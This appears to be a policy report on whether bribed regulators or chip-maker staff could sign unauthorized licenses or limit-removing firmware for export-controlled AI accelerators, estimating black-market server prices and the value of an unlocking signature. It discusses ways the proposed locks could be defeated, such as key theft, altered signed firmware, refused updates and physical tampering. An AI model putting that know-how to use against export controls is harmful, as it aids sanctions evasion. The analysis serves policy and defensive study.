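# Could a bribe buy an unauthorized AI chip license? Incentives facing the insiders who sign

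## How chip licenses and signed firmware would work, and who could be bribed

Chip licensing is a proposal for enforcing export controls on AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 and B300. An accelerator would run only while it held a valid license, a digital file signed by a regulator, and would stop when the license expired. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced accelerators to China since 2022, but smugglers have evaded the restrictions on a large scale. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites one estimate that more than 450,000 advanced chips reached China illegally in 2024 and 2025. A smuggled chip works normally today, but under this scheme it would not run without a signed license.

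A valid signature would be worth money to anyone whose chips had stopped working without one. Suppose a buyer in China holds 10,000 accelerators that smugglers diverted from a data center in a third country. Inspectors found the racks empty, the regulator stopped issuing license files for those chips, and all 10,000 have halted. The buyer can attack the hardware chip by chip, or offer a bribe to someone who can produce a signature the chips will accept. Whether the bribe succeeds depends on what 10,000 working accelerators are worth to the buyer, what the insider stands to lose, and whether one insider is enough, since the usual safeguard is to require two.

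A chip license is a signed digital file that lets one identified chip do a set amount of work. It differs from an export license, which is a government's legal permission to ship controlled goods abroad. A company could hold an export license for a shipment of chips and still need a steady supply of chip licenses to keep them running.

### Signatures, firmware and secure boot

A digital signature is a short string of data computed from a file and a secret number, the private key. A matching public key, which anyone may have, lets a person or a chip check that the holder of the private key signed the file and that nobody has altered it since. If the keys are long enough, nobody can forge a valid signature in any practical time without the private key. The buyer with the halted chips therefore has a better chance of getting a license by bribing someone with access to the key than by trying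 to forge a signature.

Accelerator makers already sign their firmware, the low-level software that a chip loads at startup before running the owner's software. In secure boot, the hardware checks the firmware for the manufacturer's signature and will not start the chip without a valid one. Older firmware also carries a valid signature, so if an update added a license check, an owner could avoid the check by loading the previous version. To prevent this, chips with rollback protection store a minimum version number that can only increase, and reject any firmware below that number.

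Nvidia's H100 appears to have the main features licensing would need. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, infers this from a March 2024 product brief for one version of the chip. In the brief, Nvidia describes a separate security device that authenticates the firmware before the processor boots, with rollback protection and a way to revoke keys. It is unclear how much secure memory the chip has left for recording used licenses.

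### Petrie's offline licensing design

The idea of offline licensing came from two January 2024 reports, one by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers and the other by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the RAND Corporation. Petrie worked out the simplest version that a firmware update could deliver, including to chips already sold. "Offline" means the chip needs no network connection. An owner can collect the chips' identification numbers, send them to the regulator (by email, in the simplest case) and carry the licenses back to the chips.

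Each license is a small file with three entries: the device ID of the chip it is for, a license number, and an allowance in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The regulator signs the file with its private key. The chip then goes through these steps:

1. It starts up through secure boot and looks in its memory for an unused license.
2. It compares the device ID in the license with its own, so that one license cannot serve a whole data center.
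3. It checks that the license number is higher than any it has accepted before, so that nobody can use the same license twice.
4. It checks that the allowance is a reasonable number, and verifies the signature against the regulator's public key, which the firmware carries.
5. If every check passes, it records the license number in secure memory and adds the allowance to a meter. If it finds no valid license, it sends an error message and refuses to compute.
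6. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero the chip halts and looks for the next license.

Petrie's sample license allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles. At two billion cycles a second, a round figure for a current accelerator, the license lasts 500,000 seconds, or just under six days. Keeping 10,000 chips running for a year would take about 630,000 such licenses.

A regulator could grant bigger allowances, and might have to. The safest place Petrie finds for recording used licenses is a bank of eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can burn once and never restore, and a chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each license burns one fuse, a chip with 100 spare fuses would run out after about 19 months of six-day licenses. Longer licenses solve that problem, but they also make each unauthorized signature worth more. Under this design, the regulator can't recall a license that a chip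 has accepted and can only withhold the next one.

Owners could also hoard licenses in case the regulator stops issuing them. To prevent this, Petrie proposes attestation, in which the chip produces a signed report about its own state. Before issuing more licenses, the regulator would require this report as proof that the owner had used the earlier ones. This only helps if the person issuing licenses insists on the proof, which a bribed signer would not do.

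For chips without enough secure memory, Petrie describes a variant in which the chip generates a new request containing random data every time it boots, then waits for the regulator to sign it. He proposes this to stop reuse, but it would also make a bribe harder to sustain, because the insider would have to sign a new request every time the buyer restarted a chip.

### What an insider could sell

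Petrie lists the loss of the regulator's private key among the attacks on the design, since whoever holds the key can write licenses that chips will accept as authentic. He suggests having several regulators sign each license, or some fraction of them, such as two out of three. On the manufacturer's side, he warns that someone could steal the key that signs firmware, or that an employee could introduce a backdoor or create a modified version. He advises keeping that key secure but doesn't propose requiring a second signature. Elsewhere he recommends that outside auditors and researchers test the design.

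This leaves the most important part of the defense weak, because the regulator's public key is part of the firmware. Firmware with a valid signature from the manufacturer could contain a different public key or omit the license check, and then it would not matter how many regulators had to sign a license.

An insider could therefore sell either a chip license or limit-removing firmware, meaning validly signed firmware that drops the license check or a performance cap. A chip license unlocks one chip for one allowance, so the buyer in the example would need at least 10,000 signatures, and another 10,000 each time the allowances ran out. The insider would have to keep signing for as long as the buyer wanted to compute. Each license names its chip, so if the regulator keeps a log of what it signs, the log would list thousands of chips that inspectors had already reported missing.

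Firmware that removes the limits needs only one signature. The same file can serve every chip of the model, including the buyer's 10,000 and anyone else's, and it doesn't run out with use. The manufacturer could respond by publishing new firmware and raising the minimum version number, but a chip's stored minimum rises only when its owner installs the change, and the owner of smuggled chips has a strong reason to refuse. Petrie notes that honest mistakes create the same problem, because chips last updated before a flawed release can keep using that release indefinitely. Owners would presumably also refuse an update that revoked the signing key.

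Altered firmware is harder to produce than a license because somebody has to write and test it before it is signed, which may involve people besides the signer. There appears to be no public information on how many people at Nvidia must approve a firmware signature.

### The people who could be approached

A signing insider is an employee or official who can approve or produce a signature that chips will accept. At the regulator, this would be the official who approves applications for chip licenses or operates the signing key. Petrie leaves open which body should do this job, but argues that it probably should not be the chip manufacturer, which has a conflict of interest. The manufacturer could still distribute the license files. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department office that handles export licenses. The Congressional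 Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the bureau would need ten full-time employees for the extra work under a pending chip-tracking bill. Chip licensing would be a different and probably heavier task, but the number of people with authority to sign might still be small.

The signing insider at the manufacturer would be someone with authority over firmware releases or access to the signing key. A smuggler might also get a license without a corrupt signer, by filing a false application that an honest official approves.

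A buyer might also have to approach a second approver. A two-person rule, which the literature on corruption calls the four-eyes principle, requires two authorized people to approve an act. Chips can enforce the rule by requiring signatures from two separate keys, as in Petrie's proposal for several regulators, so that one insider alone cannot produce a license the chip will accept. An office can also enforce it by procedure, with two people approving and a single key signing. The chip then receives only one signature and cannot check whether the second person looked at the request, and anyone with direct access to the key could sign without that person's approval. If a chip accepts signatures from any two of three regulators, the buyer can choose which two to approach.

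### Where the law and the products stand in December 2026

No US law requires an AI accelerator to have a chip license, and no accelerator on the market is known to need one. Petrie estimated in 2024 that firmware-based licensing could reach chips within a year. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) still treated licensing as something governments might adopt in future. It listed protection against physical tampering by well-resourced attackers, possibly including states, as an open problem. Nvidia has objected to remote disabling on principle. The company said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025).

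Congress is close to requiring chip tracking, a weaker measure. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). The act is one of three China-related export control measures that lawmakers want in the annual defense bill. The House passed its version of the defense bill in July by 216 votes to 212 (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). On December 3, Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott agreed to attach all three measures. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that his was the last approval needed and that House and Senate leaders had already agreed. As of December 4, the final text was still to come and the bill was not yet law.

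The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to verify whether an exported accelerator has been diverted. Under the House committee's version, Commerce would choose among about four options, including location signals from the chip and periodic inspections (Rehman 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). The requirement would take effect up to a year after enactment, so perhaps not until December 2027.

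Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the bill's sponsor offered in June as an addition to the defense bill, weighs against chip licensing. Under one clause, nothing in the text directs Commerce to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism." A license check that halts the chip when the license runs out is hard to tell apart from a kill switch. However, the clause is not an outright ban, and the amendment's definition of a chip security mechanism covers firmware in general terms. The amendment also lets Commerce require enhanced mechanisms later, on a schedule that could run to about four years after enactment. An administration that wanted licensing might try to use these provisions, but new legislation seems the more likely route, and the final wording may differ from the June text.

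A tracking law would create its own targets for bribery, such as the auditor who counts the chips or the company officer who attests that none are missing. They could sell a false report. The chips would run with or without it, so the briber would be paying for time before discovery, whereas a license signer's price would reflect the value of using the chips.

Nvidia's own software follows the tracking model, with functions that monitor chips but don't stop them from working. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for government audits. The tool covers more than 100,000 data center GPUs. *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that it combines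 server data with communication delays, which indicate distance. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that the tool is free and open source, and that Nvidia also offers it for monitoring GPU health and cryptographically checking GPU integrity.

Nobody has bribed a chip-license signer, because nobody holds that job yet. Firmware signers do exist, but there is no license check for them to remove, and a smuggled H100 runs on the firmware it came with. Any estimate of how large a bribe would be has to rest on indirect evidence, starting with what buyers in China already pay for restricted hardware.

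## What restricted Nvidia servers sell for in China

In late November 2026, vendors in Shenzhen were asking at least $3 million for a server that costs $500,000 to $600,000 in the United States. The server holds eight B300s, which are among Nvidia's most powerful accelerators and require a US export license for sale to China. A year earlier, the same server cost about 4 million yuan (a little under $600,000) in China and about $500,000 in the United States. The premium over the US price has therefore grown from about $11,000 per GPU to at least $300,000.

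The premium is the most direct evidence of what Chinese buyers will pay to get around the export controls. But the recent figures, which would make the largest bribes worth paying, are much less well supported than the earlier ones.

### The price of a B300 server since late 2025

The two earliest prices come from Reuters. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) spoke to four anonymous industry sources and reported on April 30 that a B300 server cost about 7 million yuan in China, up from about 4 million in late 2025. Two of the four also gave the US price at both dates.

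By June, Chinese chip traders were telling the Financial Times that the DGX B300, Nvidia's own version of the server, cost more than 8 million yuan. OODA Loop's *Nvidia’s banned AI chips double in price on China’s black market* reports that the newspaper put the US retail price at about $400,000. Reuters had reported $550,000 in April. The reason for the difference is unclear, so the table below gives the June premium as a range.

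The prices for September and late November come from the Washington Post, which spoke to vendors in Shenzhen's Huaqiangbei electronics market. *Banned Nvidia Chips Are Still on Sale in Shenzhen* (Shalev, 2026) repeats the newspaper's figures of $3 million to $3.4 million, up from $2 million two months before. The US price in that report came from Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution.

The early November price is less clear. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, gives $2.8 million as the black-market price of a B300 "rack", which could mean one eight-GPU server or a much larger machine. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, calls the same $2.8 million a markup, which would make the full price higher. The figure fits the other prices best if it is the full price of one eight-GPU server.

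| Date | Price in China | US price | Premium per server | Premium per GPU | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan ($590,000) | $500,000 | $90,000 | $11,000 | Pan and colleagues |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | $550,000 | $450,000 | $56,000 | Pan and colleagues |
| June 2026 | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | $400,000 to $550,000 | $550,000 to $700,000 | $69,000 to $88,000 | OODA Loop |
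| September 2026 | $2 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | $1.4 to $1.5 million | $175,000 to $188,000 | Shalev |
| Early November 2026 | $2.8 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | $2.2 to $2.3 million | $275,000 to $288,000 | Downing |
| Late November 2026 | $3 to $3.4 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | $2.4 to $2.9 million | $300,000 to $360,000 | Shalev |

The table also uses Chan's November US price for September, when the price may have been slightly different. This hardly matters, because US prices have moved by perhaps $100,000 in a year while Chinese prices have risen by more than $2 million.

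### Older chips and earlier years

Prices of less powerful hardware rose more steeply in the first half of 2026 than the price of the B300 server, which doubled over roughly the same period. Servers built on the A100, an accelerator Nvidia launched in 2020, went from about 200,000 yuan in late 2025 to as much as 600,000 ($88,000 at the April exchange rate), according to traders' figures in Tom's Hardware's *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. The RTX Pro 6000, a workstation card popular with start-ups that run language models, went from about 50,000 yuan to as much as 130,000 ($19,000). Buyers seem to be short of computing power in general, not just the newest chips.

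Premiums were much smaller before 2026, and at times there may have been none. In 2023 Reuters reporters found what TechPowerUp describes as a thriving black market in Nvidia's best AI chips. But by 2024 so many chips had reached China that a server with eight A100s rented for about $6 an hour there, compared with $10 in the United States, according to Financial Times figures cited in GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China*.

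There doesn't seem to be a continuous price series for the H100, the leading accelerator of those years. The nearest substitute is a set of entries in a Chinese central bank registry of equipment that secures loans and leases. China Money Network's *China AI Financing Records Link $270 Million in Servers* (2026) describes five leasing agreements from May to December 2024. They covered up to 512 servers with a total declared value of 1.42 billion yuan, or roughly $390,000 per server. One batch of 128 eight-GPU servers was valued at up to $450,000 per server. The records don't show that these servers contained restricted chips, and declared lease values may differ from market prices.

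Government purchasing records give a lower figure. C4ADS (2026), a research group that traces illicit trade, found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips between July 2025 and January 2026 for $1.7 million, an average of about $30,000 per chip across several models. Until the start of 2026, a buyer willing to break the rules could apparently get restricted chips without paying many times the US price.

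### Why prices rose in 2026

Reuters' sources said the shortage began in March 2026, when federal prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro. The prosecutors allege that he ran a $2.5 billion scheme to send Supermicro servers to China through a sham company in Southeast Asia. Liaw has pleaded not guilty. Gerut (2026) reports in *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* that the case did not name Supermicro or its other executives. Two senators wrote in a letter on the Senate Banking Committee's website that the servers allegedly contained H200s and the more advanced B200s.

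The arrest frightened other middlemen, and Taiwan and Malaysia, which had been transit points for chips bound for China, opened their own smuggling investigations. The trade had become increasingly risky for intermediaries. Il Sole 24 Ore's *In China, Nvidia chips are selling at record prices* quotes one trader who told the Financial Times, "The loopholes have narrowed."

Legal imports might have relieved the shortage, but hardly any arrived. In December 2025 the Trump administration decided to allow sales to China of the H200, an older and weaker chip than the B300. Two months later, a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold none there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Chinese customs had orders to block the chips because Beijing was trying to move companies to domestic suppliers such as Huawei. Nvidia's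 first shipments got through around September 2026, but *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* (Fadilpasic, 2026) describes them as small and tightly controlled.

Meanwhile, demand was growing quickly. According to Morgan Stanley figures cited by Reuters, Chinese models' share of the world's AI usage, measured by the amount of text processed, rose from 5% to 32% in the year to March 2026. Large customers were still testing Huawei's newest inference chip in the first half of the year, and production was limited.

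All of this explains the doubling of prices by June fairly well. Their near doubling again by September and the further rise of half or more after that are harder to explain. Chinese companies can also rent Nvidia chips in data centers abroad, but this became harder in the autumn. Nvidia told cloud companies to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers under new contracts (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*). A US rule on remote access followed on November 19. But the price had already reached $2.8 million by November 7, so the rule can explain at most the last increase, unless traders were anticipating it.

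The rule may eventually push prices in China down. Since it took effect, sellers have offered thousands of B300s, including some meant for data centers that rent to Chinese companies, according to *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026). Those chips are outside China, and sellers want to get rid of them. With a premium of over $2 million per server, some will probably end up in Shenzhen.

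### How much gets through, and who profits

The Supermicro case is the largest smuggling prosecution so far. If its servers cost around $500,000 each, $2.5 billion would have bought about 5,000 of them, or 40,000 GPUs. Tavenner cites an estimate of at least 450,000 chips for 2024 and 2025, more than ten times as many. The research firm SemiAnalysis also puts the total in the hundreds of thousands.

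The other cases are much smaller:

- In Operation Gatekeeper, a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company pleaded guilty in October 2025. The scheme involved Nvidia GPUs worth $160 million, according to Newsio's *U.S. uncovers scheme to reroute Nvidia GPUs worth $160 million to China* (2025).
- In Florida, prosecutors said that a scheme using a fake real estate company had sent 400 A100s to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Law enforcement stopped two further shipments, one of ten supercomputers with H100s and one of 50 H200s.
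- Prosecutors allege that Matthew Kelly, Stanley Yi Zheng and Tommy Shad English tried to buy 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, through supposed customers in Thailand. The seller's compliance checks stopped the order, and a later attempt to buy 500 servers also failed.

C4ADS instead searched trade records and found 50 shipments between 2023 and 2025 that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. They were worth $13.4 million in total, but C4ADS counted only chips that the records mention explicitly and considers its figures almost certainly too low. It also examined Megaspeed, a Singapore company that imported $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware from 2022 to 2025. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist in November 2026. Nobody has established how much of that hardware reached China, and the company denies wrongdoing.

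Evidence on what middlemen earn is scarce. Kelly allegedly wrote in March 2024 that there were "millions" in profit on each order. The order he and his partners had attempted a few months earlier was for $170 million, so a profit of, say, $5 million would have been only 3%. The servers in that order cost about $227,000 each. Those in the 2024 leasing records averaged $390,000, or about $20,000 more per GPU. This difference is a very rough guide to the early H100 premium, since the order mixed several models and the leasing records may describe different ones.

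The gross margin would be far larger today. A B300 server bought at the US price and sold at the late November quotes would leave $2.4 million to $2.9 million to divide among the front company, the shippers, the importer and the vendor. No published case gives the actual split. But a smuggling network that makes anything close to that on each server could afford to bribe people along the way, and a large buyer could afford more.

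### Nvidia's view of the problem

Nvidia has played down the scale of smuggling, saying in the past that it had found no evidence of diversion, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's biggest SEA customer exposes the limits of US AI export controls*. Reuters' *US lawmakers ask whether Nvidia CEO’s smuggling remarks misled regulators* (2026) reports that after the Supermicro charges, two senators asked the Commerce Department to investigate whether remarks by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had misled the officials who approved its exports. More recently, Nvidia has argued that diverting complex systems is "a recipe for failure" because it provides no support or repairs for them, and that enforcement is effective.

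The trade in restricted Nvidia servers is hard to call marginal, given the prosecutions and the estimates of total volume. A few hundred thousand chips could still be a small share of what Nvidia sells worldwide, and enforcement does seem to have raised prices. But buyers who pay five times the US price for a server without a warranty evidently expect it to work. They can also get repairs without one. GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), a field investigation, found independent shops in China that repair banned GPUs and salvage parts from dead ones.

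### How far the prices can be trusted

The prices in the table are what traders and other industry sources told reporters, not recorded sales, and a trader with stock to sell has a reason to quote high. The April figure has the best support because it came from four people, two of whom also gave the US price. The late November figures are asking prices for hardware that nobody could authenticate. Vendors wanted a deposit before showing anyone a server, so some may not have had a server to sell.

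Loan documents seen by Bloomberg provide a partial check on server prices. According to the documents, which Stan (2026) summarizes in *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China*, a Beijing company called Lingmeixin agreed in August 2026 to rent 32 B300 servers in the western Chinese city of Qingyang to Moonshot AI, one of China's leading AI developers. Lingmeixin, whose website describes it as a drone distributor, borrowed 200 million yuan ($30 million) from a bank to buy the servers from a company that mainly sells alcoholic drinks. Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with Lingmeixin.

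The loan comes to about $940,000 per server. If the bank lent no more than the purchase price, the premium was at least $48,000 per GPU. If it lent 60% of the price, each server cost about $1.6 million, which is between the June and September figures. But the rental contract also secured the loan, so the bank may have lent a larger share of the price than it would have against the hardware alone.

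A company in Shanghai pledged a GB300 rack, a larger machine that normally holds 72 GPUs of the same generation, for a second loan of $14 million (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site*). That is about $194,000 per GPU, while the late November quotes for B300 servers work out at $375,000 to $425,000 per GPU. Lenders normally lend less than the hardware is worth, so the loan is compatible with very high prices but doesn't confirm the quotes.

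Even if the quotes are accurate, they are for single servers. The buyer's 10,000 halted accelerators would fill 1,250 servers, which would cost about $4 billion at $3.2 million each. Nobody has shown that the Shenzhen market could supply that many. An order of that size might drive the price up much further, or a large importer might offer a discount to win it. Many big Chinese technology companies avoid owning restricted hardware because they fear US sanctions, so the buyers paying the highest prices may be smaller firms that urgently need a few machines.

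The April premium of $56,000 per GPU is the safest starting point for estimating a bribe, and the Lingmeixin loan suggests the premium was at least close to that in August. It was probably higher in December, but $300,000 is best treated as an upper estimate until there is evidence of a completed sale at that price.

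## What an unauthorized license or firmware image would be worth

In November 2025 a B300 rented for $4.55 an hour, or about $40,000 a year, according to an index from the start-up Liquid Compute, cited in The Next Web's *B300 rental prices fall as Asia's data centres look for US buyers* (2026). The price premium on the chip in China was then only about $11,000. Someone whose B300s had stopped working without a license would have had good reason to pay more than $11,000 per chip for another year of computing.

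The two figures differ because they are prices for different things. Buyers pay the premium to have a working chip moved across a border. They would pay for a signature to make a locked chip work, so a signature could be worth a lot even in a country where chips carry no premium.

The premium still matters indirectly because a buyer with locked chips could replace them with smuggled ones that work. But a replacement costs the full Chinese price, which was about $125,000 per B300 in April 2026, including a $56,000 premium.

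### Calculating the unlocking value

The unlocking value is the most a buyer would pay for an unauthorized signature, given the other ways of getting the same computing. For a number of chips N, it is:

unlocking value = N × the lesser of G and A

G is the gain from having a working chip instead of a locked one. It equals what the working chip would earn while the signature lasts, minus running costs and whatever the locked chip would bring in, for example as parts. A is the extra cost of getting the same computing from the cheapest alternative.

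Suppose a working chip would earn $40,000 over a year, and the buyer could rent an equivalent one for $30,000. The buyer would then pay at most $30,000 for a year of licenses. If the rent rose to $60,000, the limit would be $40,000, because above that the buyer would do better to leave the chip idle.

Some routes cost the same however many chips they unlock. A firmware flaw, for instance, might work on every chip of a model. For comparison with other routes, A is the total cost of such a route divided by N, so it can be very small for a large fleet.

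A buyer would offer at most the value of unlocking the chips, minus the other costs of arranging the bribe. An insider might accept much less.

### One license, a cluster and a fleet

In April 2026, short-term contracts for a B300 server in China reached 190,000 yuan a month, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia B300 servers sell for $1 million in China* (2026). At seven yuan to the dollar, that is about $27,000 a month for the server's eight GPUs, or $4.65 per GPU-hour.

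Petrie's sample license allows 10<sup>15</sup> clock cycles, which last about 163 hours at 1.7 billion cycles a second. (The rounder figure of two billion, used earlier, gives 139 hours.) At the April rental price, 163 hours is worth about $760. A share of that is too little to risk prison for, so a corrupt license signer would have to sell in bulk.

If the buyer's 10,000 halted accelerators are B300s, running them for a year would take about 540,000 licenses and provide 87.6 million GPU-hours, worth $407 million before accounting for alternatives. Firmware that removes the limits would need only one signature, and on 100,000 chips it would unlock computing worth about $4.1 billion a year.

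A fleet of 100,000 chips is large but plausible, given the estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 chips into China in two years. Chen (陈, 2026), in the industry intelligence column *B300半年涨三倍；大厂集体绕开算力中转站*, reports that one large company in eastern China was trying to buy possibly more than 10,000 B300 servers. Ten thousand of these servers would hold 80,000 GPUs.

Rents have risen a good deal since April. Liquid Compute's index stood at $7.19 per GPU-hour on November 24, down from $7.72 at the end of October. The cloud company Nebius has charged $9.50 for a B300 since October 1, according to TMTPost's (钛媒体) *GPU租赁最高涨21%*. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives an implied rental price of $10.85 on November 28. These are international rents. The most recent Chinese figure comes from Moonshot AI's disputed contract for 32 servers, which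 Stan puts at $64.8 million, or about $253,000 per GPU.

The hourly rate in that contract would be $9.60 if it runs for three years, or $28.90 if it runs for one. Bloomberg estimated that Moonshot was paying roughly 350% more than the US rate, which fits a term of about one year.

| Rent used | Per GPU-hour | One license | 10,000 chips, one year | 100,000 chips, one year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China, April 2026 (The Next Web) | $4.65 | $760 | $407 million | $4.1 billion |
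| Liquid Compute index, November 24 (The Next Web) | $7.19 | $1,170 | $630 million | $6.3 billion |
| Nebius list price (TMTPost) | $9.50 | $1,550 | $832 million | $8.3 billion |
| Implied price, November 28 (EconoTimes) | $10.85 | $1,770 | $950 million | $9.5 billion |
| Moonshot contract, if for one year (Stan) | $28.90 | $4,720 | $2.5 billion | $25 billion |

These figures are gross, because rent normally includes electricity and hosting, which the buyer would still have to pay for. In a shortage, short-term rents also tend to overstate the value of a whole year's use. TMTPost's *11月英伟达B200现货租赁价格较半年前上涨28%* gives figures for the B200, the B300's predecessor, from the data company Silicon Data. Between May and November the spot rent rose by 28%, but the rent on 24-month contracts rose by only 14%. Customers signing long contracts apparently expect the shortage to ease.

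Chip rents may already have started to fall. According to a machine-written summary, JRJ's (金融界) *SemiAnalysis称英伟达B300、GB300租赁合同价11月环比降10%* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis found that contract rents for the B300 fell by 10% in November. Elon Musk replied that only clusters below about 5,000 GPUs were getting cheaper, and that rents for large clusters with fast connections were still rising sharply. If he is right, 10,000 connected chips are worth more than the average rent suggests. But he is not a neutral observer, because his company SpaceX rents out computing and was looking for more at the time.

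The Moonshot figure is much harder to accept as a general rate. Moonshot would have had little reason to pay $28.90 an hour in August if it could rent the same chip abroad for around $7. Either it could not get enough capacity abroad, it had another reason to want the servers in China, or the documents are wrong, as the company maintains.

### The remote-access rule

Renting AI chips abroad used to be the obvious legal alternative to smuggling. It probably held down rental prices in China, which in April were no higher than the international index even though a B300 server there cost nearly twice the US price.

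A US rule in force since November 19, 2026 has closed much of this route. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) says the rule should stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the main provisions.

An exporter now needs an export license if it knows its chips will go to a data center that provides "significant" computing to Chinese companies, including their foreign subsidiaries. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of total processing performance, the measure of chip speed in US export rules. An H100 has about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, or fewer B300s.

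The rule counts linked data centers together, so an operator can't stay below the threshold by splitting a cluster across several buildings. It also covers chips that a data center bought for other customers and later used to serve Chinese ones. Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license or "face future export restrictions." Separately, most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand now need a license, with an exception for companies headquartered in the US.

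Suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*, reports that sellers have told neoclouds, smaller companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, that they will get no chips if they rent any capacity to Chinese firms. Malaysia has told 117 approved data center projects to comply with the rule. Data centers across Asia are now offering American customers capacity they had meant for Chinese ones, which helps explain why the international index fell in November.

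The fall in rents therefore does little to help a Chinese laboratory that can no longer rent at the international price. The laboratory could still spread its work over many small sites, but staying below the threshold with 10,000 H100s would take at least 14 unconnected data centers. That might be enough for answering users' queries, where each server can work mostly on its own, but training a large model needs fast connections between the chips.

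The rule makes sense as an enforcement measure, but it also makes an unauthorized signature worth more. Renting abroad was one of the alternatives that limited what a buyer would pay for a signature, and that limit is now gone or much higher. The effect would be smaller if the US government granted many licenses to data centers with Chinese customers, but it is too early to tell whether it will.

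### Replacing the locked chips

In April the buyer could have replaced each halted B300 with a smuggled one for about $125,000. If the new chip lasts four years, that is about $31,000 a year, ignoring interest, which is less than the April rent of $41,000 a year. A year of licenses for 10,000 chips would therefore have been worth at most about $313 million.

By late November a smuggled replacement cost $375,000 to $425,000, or $94,000 to $106,000 a year on the same assumption, which is at or above the international rents of $63,000 to $95,000. The cost of replacement therefore no longer limits the value much, unless rents inside China are as high as the Moonshot contract suggests. In that case it would limit the value for 10,000 chips to about $1 billion, well below the $2.5 billion in the table.

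This assumes that the buyer could find 10,000 replacements. The company that Chen describes was competing with another large Chinese company for B300s and had told some suppliers to limit what they sold to its rival. In at least three or four deals that Chen's source knew of, the advertised servers did not exist, and the supposed sellers were trying to collect information about the buyers' finances and computing plans.

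Once chip licensing began, the supply of replacements would also get older. Only chips whose firmware had no license check would still work without a signature, and factories would no longer make them. Their price might rise well above the November quotes.

The United States allows Nvidia to sell the H200 in China, but the first shipments have been small. The H200's implied rent was $6.88 on November 28, about 63% of the B300's. Judging by what customers pay, roughly three H200s do the work of two B300s. If Nvidia could ship H200s to China freely, buyers would have a legal alternative, which would limit the value of an unauthorized signature.

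Huawei's accelerators are the main Chinese alternative, and they compete to some extent with older Nvidia chips in the domestic rental market. In September, the price-reporting company Shanghai Metals Market started a daily rental index that converts the H100, the A100, Huawei's Ascend 910B and other chips into a common unit, though this doesn't make them interchangeable (SMM, 2026). Huawei's production is limited, and in April The Next Web described Chinese accelerators as not yet competitive with Nvidia's best systems for training the most advanced models.

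China even has some spare computing capacity. In Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say*, Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai computing company, says that surplus and shortage coexist because supply and demand don't match across chip models, regions and periods. A laboratory short of B300s may therefore find many idle chips that it can't use.

### Breaking the lock without an insider

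The buyer could also attack the chips directly. Petrie accepts that his firmware-based design is vulnerable to physical attacks, for instance on the meter that counts clock cycles. He expects these attacks might need expensive equipment and would be hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips.

The cost of tampering is unknown because no accelerator has a license check yet, but it would limit what a buyer would pay an insider. If a workshop could permanently unlock a B300 for $10,000, the buyer would pay an insider no more than $100 million for all 10,000 chips, however long the licenses lasted. Independent workshops in China already repair banned GPUs, so at least some of the skills exist.

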